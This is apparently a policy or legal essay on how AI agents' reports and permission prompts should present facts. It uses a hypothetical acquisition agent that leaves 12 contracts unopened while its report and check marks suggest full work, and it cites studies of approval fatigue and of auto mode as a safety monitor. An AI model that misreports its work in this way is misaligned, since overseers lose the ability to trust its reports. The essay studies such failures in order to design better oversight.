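Each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect task difficulty. But the participants' explanations support the same conclusion. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the acquisition run might read "list contracts, read contracts, compare terms, write findings". That process is sensible, and nothing in the flowchart would make the buyer suspect that the agent had skipped 12 contracts.

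### A clearer layout and more confidence

In the third study, the researchers tested a new display that combined the checklist and the list of assumptions with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the highlighted passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

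| Result | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the researchers' published averages. Participants accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as with the old one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants raised two fewer false alarms.

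With only 12 people, even the time saving could be due to chance. The evidence that confidence rose among people who were wrong is slightly stronger, but the 95% confidence interval for that rise barely excludes zero.

The green check marks may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's account, so participants saw a check mark even when the trace falsely stated that the agent had met a requirement. A commercial product that relied on the agent's account would show the same false check marks.

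This matters for any duty that improves only layout. The cases on buried facts concerned facts that a company had disclosed in the wrong place, and moving such a fact forward can help. In the Microsoft studies, the agent had often done a step badly without disclosing this anywhere, so there was no disclosure to move. In such cases, a clear layout can make a false account more convincing.

A placement duty therefore needs a rule about where the content comes from. If the acquisition report has a checklist, the line about contracts should show the software's count, "78 of 90 opened", instead of a check mark, whatever the agent believed.

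A supplier should also have to test a layout by planting errors and counting how many of them readers catch. Based on the figures above, it could truthfully advertise that reviewers find errors 15% faster, even though they don't find more.

The studies give some support to stating gaps openly. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two people in the second study used it to find errors. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs gave an impression of confidence.

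### A dangerous command among routine ones

Some coding agents stop and ask permission before they run a command. The layout of a permission prompt is hard to improve because the prompt is short, it appears just before the decision, and the user cannot continue without answering it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. These users are not necessarily careless, because most commands are probably harmless.

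A controlled trial provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

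Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Approving a plan is a different kind of decision from granting permission, so the number of requests may not explain the whole gap.

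Each new prompt therefore makes the next one easier to miss. If the acquisition agent had asked the buyer to approve all 1,400 actions, the request to overwrite the shared spreadsheet would have been number 1,163. It would have been buried among the other requests, even if each one was displayed prominently. The agent made only one change to a shared file, so a rule requiring it to ask before such changes would have produced a single prompt.

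Many users have already stopped reading approval prompts, a problem Anthropic had earlier called "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and in October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

Automatic approval makes the final report more important, because a user who no longer approves actions may learn about them only from the report. Auto mode looks for harmful actions, so even if it worked perfectly, it could let the agent leave 12 contracts unopened, because skipping a contract is not an action.

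### How developers check agents in practice

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents every day, and they reported similar habits. Of these developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an example from earlier research in which a developer's weekly changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000.

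Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of this code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 67% of everyone else. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. People who carefully check the finished product may therefore pay much less attention to how the agent made it.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The data were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

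Only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did. A well-organized log is of little use to the other 80% unless the final report refers them to it.

Interviews show what people do instead. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. Most never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning while it worked. When reviewing the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

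- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and other outputs for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also skimmed, looking through an agent's conversation for signs that it was going in the wrong direction.

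Dhanorkar and colleagues do not consider these shortcuts lazy, since nobody has time to read everything. But relying on the plan is risky because an agent can depart from its plan and still write a report that matches it.

One developer read and approved every line of code because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes. A duty could likewise require closer checks when other people will rely on the work.

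Skimming also differs from a proper spot check, in which the reviewer picks items at random and examines them fully. Suppose the buyer's lawyer rereads 8 of the 78 contracts that the agent opened. If the agent misread 20 of them, the lawyer has about a 92% chance of choosing at least one of those. If it misread only one, the chance is about 10%. A spot check can therefore reveal that the agent often misreads contracts, but it will probably miss a single misread contract, even one that could change the price.

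### A correct result from the wrong method

Reviewers who check only the result can miss a faulty method when the result is right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent at a biology laboratory that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

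That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached it. An acquisition agent could similarly read one of 20 contracts based on the same template and report that all 20 were normal. Even if they were, the buyer would have paid for 19 reviews that did not happen.

Human reviewers can't realistically read everything. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents took 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

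A scientist at the laboratory had a quicker check for another task, classifying leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a plot of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If this does not happen, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds because the scientist knows what a walking fly should look like, but it can miss an error that shifts every label by a single video frame.

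Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive": builders should show the signs of failure that a person can act on. In the acquisition report, a chart of the forecast revenue by contract and end date would let the buyer see the $9 million bar stop in March without reading a contract. Passi and Singh observed only one laboratory's testing program and did not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

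### The case for leaving the reading to AI

All these difficulties come from limited human attention. If an AI reader (a system that reads documents on a person's behalf) can read everything, a fact's position may no longer matter.

The case for AI readers rests on more than speed. People's performance declined as sessions got longer, but auto mode's did not. An AI reader can also answer the buyer's own questions, so the writer of a summary no longer decides what the buyer learns. It can bring together facts from distant pages and rearrange the same report for a lawyer, a lender and an engineer, whereas a placement duty fixes one layout for all of them. If a duty leads writers to cut material, they remove details that an AI reader could have used.

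Investors already make versions of this argument. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), the fund manager Wesley Gray says that facts once lay deep in corporate documents, "but now everyone has a supercomputer". Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, thinks AI makes the campaign against long filings increasingly irrelevant. Andrew Behar, who leads a shareholder advocacy group, suspects the SEC of suppressing information just when investors can handle more of it. The argument also extends Judge Browning's view that people who receive searchable files can organize them themselves.

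Some old tricks for hiding bad news work less well on AI readers. The Tippie College of Business's *Professor Scott Asay's research unveils formatting tricks in earnings disclosures* (2025) describes evidence that companies use bold type, bullet points and subheadings to draw attention to good news and away from bad. Bold type should have much less effect on software that receives only the plain text.

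An AI reader cannot recover information that a document does not contain. In *Vento*, a chatbot could have connected the fee table with the letter in the separate filing, but it could only have guessed what the bank would earn. If the acquisition report never mentions the 12 unopened contracts, an AI reader can discover them only if it also has the log and the list of all 90 contracts.

### Finding a fact without using it

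The problem is harder when the fact is in the document and the AI reader can find it. For *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote a paragraph for each of 12 American companies disclosing a risk, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They measured how much this paragraph changed a model's judgment of the company, compared with neutral paragraphs of the same length. They then added unrelated financial and legal text, up to a total of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words.

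| Document length | Effect on the main model's probability of recommending a sale | Effect on a commercial model's estimate of the chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |

The two columns measure different judgments, so only the changes within each column are comparable. The added text had nothing to do with the company, so it should not have affected either judgment. Yet once the documents reached 32,000 tokens, the risk affected the main model no more than an irrelevant paragraph would. When Liu and Liu asked that model about the risk directly, it found the right facts for all 12 companies, even in the longest documents.

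They got a similar result with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports. The model correctly answered questions about every disclosure, but removing the disclosure made almost no difference to its judgment.

An AI reader can therefore correctly answer the test question "When does the largest contract end?" and still recommend a price as though the contract would continue. A buyer who saw the correct answer, March, would naturally assume that the recommendation accounted for it.

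The paper is an early draft, and its main model is a small one that companies would not normally deploy. Liu and Liu did not test the strongest current models. In their experiments, more capable models kept more of the effect in long documents, so the gap may be smaller in the best AI readers. A buyer would still need evidence about the particular product, and testing whether it can find facts would not provide that evidence.

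Liu and Liu also tried several remedies:

- Letting the model reason for longer did not restore the effect.
- Dividing the document into parts and summarizing each one removed the effect completely, even in short documents, because the summaries left the risk out.
- Repeating the disclosure word for word near the decision helped little.
- A short, structured restatement of the relevant facts, placed just before the decision, raised the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points.

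The remedy that worked is close to the proximity rule that FTC staff recommend for human readers. It also suggests that stating the consequence is better than copying the source. For example, "$9 million of the forecast depends on a contract that may end in March" should help more than pasting in the termination clause.

The 8.5-point effect is a reason for some caution because it was larger than the main model's response in a short document, and nobody has established which response was right. Someone who chooses which risks to restate could make an AI reader overreact to those risks.

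### Position effects and filings written for machines

The position of information in a text can affect AI readers too. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, models were least accurate on tasks about words and paragraphs when the answer was in the middle. On tasks about missing sentences, though, most models did best when the sentences came from the middle, apparently because they relied on superficial clues.

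*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarizes research in which some models favored the beginning of a text and others the end. The effect also depends on length and task, and can be slight when a system retrieves relevant passages and answers from them.

Retrieval can also be biased. Many AI search tools choose which documents or passages to retrieve using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes studies that found that the start of a text influences its embedding most, and that retrieval gets worse when the relevant content comes later. If the March date is near the end of a long section, a search tool might never pass that section to the model.

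So no position in a document is safe for every AI reader. The front is still a sensible choice, because it suits people and at least some AI readers.

Some companies already exploit these weaknesses, according to Bloomberg Government, by drafting filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Bloomberg Government names none of them, and its detailed evidence comes from a class that Levy teaches. Students may not rewrite a company's disclosure, but they can reorder its paragraphs to get a more favorable response from a model. Other students then try to undo the bias. The exercise shows that reordering can work, but not how many companies do it.

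Companies already write for machines. *Companies are now writing reports tailored for AI readers* (2020), a newspaper column, discussed *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, a working paper about company filings that software increasingly reads. Writing for software can be harmless. For example, a table that software can read easily helps honest companies and their investors.

AI readers might also lead companies to say less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models a company that can choose whether to reveal something. When investors rely on AI that sometimes invents facts, they are less sure what silence means, which makes it easier for the company to stay silent. They also give less weight to some of what it does reveal. The model therefore predicts more strategic silence as AI processing increases. This result is theoretical and concerns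 voluntary disclosure, but if it is right, AI readers make mandatory disclosure more important.

Placement still matters if moving a paragraph can change what an AI reader concludes, because companies then have a reason to move it. A court applying the buried facts doctrine would have to decide whether a reasonable investor reads the filing, an AI summary or both. A company that deliberately arranged its filing to distort the AI summaries most investors use would struggle to argue that investors should have read the original.

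### When the AI reader writes the summary

Most people who use an AI reader will read only its answer or summary, which can bury facts in the same ways as the original. Suppose the acquisition agent states the March date on page 40, but the buyer's AI reader leaves it out when condensing the 60 pages into half a page. The buyer then doesn't know about the date, even though the agent's supplier can point to page 40 and the AI reader's supplier can say that every sentence in the summary is true.

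The duties that apply to the agent's closing message should therefore also apply to this summary. If it repeats the $46 million forecast, it should put the $37 million figure beside it. It should also state which pages the AI reader received in full and which it only searched. Otherwise the buyer might learn that the agent skipped 12 contracts without learning that the AI reader skipped 20 pages of the agent's report.

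The agent's supplier would keep its own duty not to bury facts, because some people will read the report directly and the bank may use a different AI reader from the buyer's. If the agent lists skipped work, departures from instructions, irreversible actions and unverified results under fixed headings, the next system can copy that list without judging what matters.

A second AI reader offers only limited protection. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. But two models that tend to miss the same part of a document can produce matching summaries that leave out the same fact.

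A buyer can measure omissions by checking summaries against a list of known facts. The buyer should also count statements that the original does not support. According to a notice by LeCompte, a 2026 paper examines both kinds of error in AI summaries of companies' risk disclosures.

The buyer can adapt Liu and Liu's method to test whether a fact affects a recommendation. The AI reader values the company once with the March clause in the documents, and again with each of five neutral paragraphs in its place. In an invented example, the valuation is $90 million with the clause and averages $91 million without it. The clause lowers the valuation by only about 1%, although it puts almost 20% of the forecast revenue at risk. There may be a good reason, such as a very low profit on the contract, but the buyer should ask for it before relying on the valuation.

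This test works only for a fact the buyer already knows. To check how the AI reader handles unfamiliar material, the buyer can have someone else plant a few serious clauses in a practice set of contracts, then see which ones appear in the summary and change the price.

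## Cheap volume and the patent office's fee on long reference lists

A buyer can test how well an AI reader copes with a long document, but that doesn't make the document shorter. Since January 2025, the US patent office has tried to discourage length itself by charging applicants who send its examiners long lists of earlier work.

Applicants for a US patent must disclose any information they know that is material to whether the invention can be patented. Most of this is prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that may show the invention is not new. Applicants list it in an information disclosure statement, which an examiner considers. If a court finds that an applicant hid something material to deceive the examiner, it can hold the patent unenforceable.

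The patent office counts an item as material if it adds to what the examiner already has and either makes a claim look unpatentable or contradicts the applicant's arguments. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) notes that the courts are stricter. Since *Therasense*, a 2011 appeals court decision, an item has been material only if the office would have refused a claim had it known about the item. By contrast, the shareholder in *TSC* did not have to show that a missing fact would have changed anyone's vote.

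Neither test requires applicants to send marginal items, but official advice on sending them is mixed. USPTO's *Aids to Compliance With Duty of Disclosure* recommends avoiding long lists, removing clearly irrelevant items, and highlighting the items known to be most significant. It also recommends submitting an item when in doubt. An applicant who leaves out the wrong item may lose the patent, whereas an unnecessary one mostly takes up the examiner's time, so a cautious lawyer will usually include a doubtful item.

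Highlighting parts of a document can also mislead an examiner. The USPTO describes a 2000 case in which an applicant submitted a 29-page Japanese document with a one-page partial translation and a short explanation. Both covered less important parts of the document, and the most damaging passages were left untranslated. The court held that applicants need not translate everything, but must not direct the examiner away from what matters.

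### Burying in *Penn Yan* and *Molins*

Penn Yan Boats owned a patent on a boat with a tunnel in its hull, which let the propeller sit higher so the boat could run in shallow water. Donald Wollard, who ran the rival company Sea Lark, had invented such a boat first and had his own patent. In November 1969, after the examiner had allowed Penn Yan's claims, the company's lawyer sent the patent office a list of 13 more patents, with Wollard's last.

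The lawyer wrote that a search before the application had turned up all 13 patents. That search could not have found Wollard's patent, which the office issued only five weeks before the letter and more than a year after Penn Yan applied. The examiner had done his own search 12 days before Wollard's patent was issued, so he had no reason to know about it apart from the letter. Mehrtens (1972), in *Penn Yan Boats, Inc. v. Sea Lark Boats, Inc.*, concluded that the lawyer meant to "bury" Wollard's patent among old ones, and held Penn Yan's patent unenforceable.

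The list had only thirteen items and was in numerical order, so the newest patent came last. The false description hid that patent better than the length of the list did. An agent could do the same by putting the contract that may end in March in a short list headed "routine renewals". *Penn Yan* involved more than burying, however. The lawyer had also withheld the patent he had told his client was the most pertinent, and Mehrtens relied on the misstatements as well as the failure to point out Wollard's patent.

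The volume was much greater in *Molins*, a dispute about automated machine tools. In the late 1960s, Dennis Whitson of the British company Molins learned of an earlier publication, known in the case as Wagenseil. He decided it fully anticipated one of the company's inventions and dropped the foreign applications for that invention, but never told the US patent office about it. His successor, Ivan Hirsh, later found Wagenseil in the files. In 1984, Hirsh and the company's American lawyer, John Smith, sent the office a list that included it.

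According to Nies's partial dissent in *Molins Plc, and John Coventry Smith, Jr. v. Textron, Inc*, the list of references ran to 11 pages and more than 90 items. Wagenseil, one of the references, appeared on page 4 without explanation. When the patent office re-examined the patent, Molins cited the items again in a 783-page response. The trial judge considered this equivalent to not disclosing Wagenseil at all.

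Most of the appeals court disagreed. In *Molins PLC v. Textron, Inc*, Lourie (1995) wrote for the majority, which upheld the finding against Whitson but reversed the one against Hirsh and Smith. As the dissent quotes the majority, Hirsh and Smith had disclosed the references fairly soon after finding them, and the examiner had initialed each one as considered. The majority therefore found no clear and convincing evidence that the two intended to conceal Wagenseil. Nies replied that the examiner had to find "a needle in a haystack", and that one of the two Wagenseil publications was crossed out and not initialed.

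The majority in *Molins* held only that nobody had proved bad intent, not that 783 pages were a good way to disclose one important document. That makes the case a poor model for AI reports, since an agent's intent is even harder to prove than a lawyer's.

American trial courts still disagree about whether burying prior art can count as misconduct. *Is "Burying" Important Prior Art in a Large Number of Insignificant References*, from the law firm Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton, reviews three rulings from 2023. A Delaware court let Intel argue at trial that a rival had buried key references. A Texas court held that hiding references "in a sea of other references" is not withholding them. An Illinois court thought that a document listed with only six others could not be buried.

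The same year, the patent office's appeal board doubted the evidence that had helped Hirsh and Smith. It reasoned that an examiner's initials beside almost 100 references did not show that the examiner had evaluated them sufficiently. Likewise, an overseer's "approved" on a 60-page report does not show that the overseer read it carefully.

### How the size fee works

The fee depends on the total number of items an applicant has listed over the course of an application. The amounts come from USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS) Size Fee*, and the shares come from the office's 2024 rule.

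| Items listed so far | Total fee | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | None | About 87% |
| 51 to 100 | $200 | About 5% |
| 101 to 200 | $500 | About 4% |
| More than 200 | $800 | About 4% |

Some patent applicants list thousands or even tens of thousands of references. The USPTO says the extra time it gives examiners for large lists comes to about 80,000 hours and $10 million a year. Other applicants had been paying for that time through their own fees. The office wants applicants who submit long lists to cover more of the cost, and hopes some will remove irrelevant items so examiners can concentrate on the rest.

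The count is cumulative, so an applicant cannot avoid the fee by sending five lists of 50 items. Duplicates count too. If the applicant doesn't pay, or doesn't state which fee is due, the office keeps the list on file but the examiner does not consider it.

The fee stops rising after 200 items, so an applicant who has already passed that number pays nothing more for the next thousand. By the office's figures, an extra hour of examining costs $125 ($10 million divided by 80,000 hours). The top fee of $800 therefore covers 6.4 hours, or about 2.3 seconds per item on a list of 10,000.

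Neither the rule nor the guide gives figures on whether lists have become shorter since January 2025, and experience with an older fee is a reason not to assume that they have. Applicants can pay to continue an examination after a final rejection, and since the 2013 fiscal year the patent office has charged more for second and later requests. These requests made up about 30% of filings in 2011 and 29% in 2018. The share fell to 23% by 2022, but the office thinks the higher fee is unlikely to be the reason.

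In 2006, the office had proposed a different remedy, requiring applicants who listed more than 20 items to explain the relevance of each, but it never adopted the proposal. Having to write 200 explanations would give a human lawyer a strong reason to send fewer items. An AI system could write them in minutes, and the examiner would then have to read 200 explanations in addition to the items themselves.

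### What a page costs to write and to read

That difference matters for most older disclosure duties because they rest on the assumption that long disclosures cost money to produce. A company that wants to swamp its opponent with documents has to pay people to collect and check them. This expense limits length without any rule, but AI largely removes it.

The 60-page acquisition report would cost about $1 to write and $250 to read, if the reader's time costs the same $125 an hour as a patent examiner's. At 500 words a page, the report has 30,000 words, or about 40,000 tokens, the pieces of words by which developers charge. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was $25 per million tokens of output. Reading the report at two minutes a page takes two hours.

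| | One report | Ten reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | $1 | $10 |
| Time to read | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost of reading | $250 | $2,500 |
| Difference in cost | $249 | $2,490 |

Reading costs 250 times as much as writing in both columns, but the absolute difference grows with every report. Time is a tighter limit than money, because ten agents can write ten reports at once, while a buyer can read only four in an eight-hour day. If the buyer's lawyer and bank also read every report, the total cost of reading triples without any change in the cost of writing.

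A person writing one page an hour at the same hourly rate would take 60 hours to produce the report, at a cost of $7,500. That is 30 times the cost of reading it, and it would have given the writer a good reason to stop at ten pages.

The $1 does not include the cost of examining the contracts or any reasoning the model does before it writes. The buyer wants the contracts examined however long the report is. Padding a ten-page report to 60 pages adds only 83 cents of output, but the reader spends another 100 minutes on it, worth about $208. Token prices vary between models, but even at ten times this price the full report would cost only $10 to write.

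### Bug reports and grant applications

The volunteers behind curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, have experienced this imbalance. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-written text and that only about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from above 15% in earlier years. Three or four people spent half an hour or more on each report.

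At the low end, each report took the team an hour and a half. With 5% of reports identifying a real flaw, the team had to spend 30 hours reading 20 reports for each one it found. At 15%, it would have taken about ten hours.

Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports but thought this would be hostile for an open project. Instead, curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. That made bad reports less profitable without making good ones harder to send.

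Even when AI reports improve, there can be more of them than people have time to read. In April 2026, Stenberg described a new flood of reports, many of them very good, that took hours of work a day.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, responded to a similar problem in July 2025 by announcing that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. Some researchers had been submitting large numbers, perhaps with the help of AI, and one had sent more than 40 in a single round. NIH already limited the length of each application, but that did not limit how many a researcher could send.

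### Charging for pages

A buyer could write a fee for long reports into its contract with an agent's supplier. At $125 an hour, a page that takes two minutes to read costs the reader about $4.17, while writing it costs less than two cents. If the supplier paid $4.17 for every page after the tenth, a 60-page report would cost it an extra $208. Unlike the patent office's fee, this charge would keep rising with length.

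A fee applies to substance as well as padding, though. An agent that found 30 real problems might owe more than one that found none, and the supplier could save $4.17 by deleting the page with the March date. Some commenters raised a similar objection to the patent fee, telling USPTO that applicants would submit fewer references and that patent quality would suffer. The office answered that most applications would not incur the fee, which does not address what happens to the others.

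Fees therefore suit open systems, in which many strangers send material to one reader. A buyer who has hired one supplier can instead specify a shorter report.

### Length caps and the facts they force out

A length cap is easier to enforce than a fee, but it can force out material facts. Suppose the closing message is limited to 300 words, and the agent has found 12 material problems that take 40 words each to explain. Explaining them all would take 480 words, so the agent would have to leave out at least five.

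The agent could instead describe each problem in one 15-word line, for a total of 180 words, and link each line to a fuller explanation. If even these lines did not fit, it should exceed the cap and state why. The cap would then limit everything except the bare statement of material facts. An agent could abuse this exception by calling every finding material, so an overseer would have to check the extra items and reject reports that used the exception for trivia.

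The usual reply to the objection is that the full record can stay available alongside a short report. That protects the evidence, but it could also let the supplier use a version of Hirsh and Smith's defense and argue that the March date was on page 40 all along.

A contract could prevent this by treating the longer record as the patent office treats unpaid lists, as "filed but not considered". The supplier could not then use that record to show that it had disclosed a material fact, so it would have a strong reason to put the March date in the short report. The buyer would still have all 60 pages and the log.

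The agent should also keep a list of what it left out. The USPTO suggests that lawyers record any information they considered and discarded as immaterial, and why. A line such as "March end date omitted because the customer usually renews" would show an overseer where the agent's judgment went wrong. Reading a sample of these lines takes a few minutes.

### Reading budgets

Caps usually apply to one document at a time, so a set of documents that each meet the cap can still take more time than the reader has. An overseer could instead limit total reading time, for example to two hours for everything the agents deliver on ten companies. At two minutes a page, that is 60 pages in total, or six per company.

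The overseer does not have to divide the time equally. The agents could write a one-page summary for each company. Reading all the summaries would take 20 minutes, leaving 100 minutes for the companies with the most serious problems. Splitting reports into more files would not help the supplier, because the budget covers them all.

The patent office did roughly the opposite when it gave examiners more time for longer lists. That was fair to the examiners, but it let applicants decide how much of the office's time to use.

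Page counts are a crude measure of reading time, since a page of contract terms takes longer to read than a page of plain description. The buyer should time a few readers before relying on two minutes a page. A reading budget can also be too small for the decision, because five minutes may be enough to reject a company but not to buy one. If the material facts do not fit, the agent should ask for more time before it finishes the report. Even reviewers with enough time miss errors that an agent's account conceals.

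### Detail on request

Because agents can write cheaply, they also have less need to write everything in advance. A human consultant who has moved on to another client may be slow and expensive to call back, so it makes sense to put every detail in the report. An agent can explain a contract clause as soon as the buyer asks, for a few cents, so it could leave most of the 60 pages unwritten until somebody wants them.

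This works for supporting detail, such as the full text of a clause or the steps of a calculation, but not for facts the reader does not know to ask about, such as the March date. The report must therefore include material facts from the start, with a short list of the further detail available.

The answers must also come from records that already exist. If the buyer asks in June why the agent left 12 contracts unopened, a model may give a plausible reason that played no part in the original run. The supplier should keep the log, the contracts and the agent's working files for as long as the buyer may have questions, and each answer should link to the records it relies on. If the records contain no reason, the agent should say that it cannot tell.
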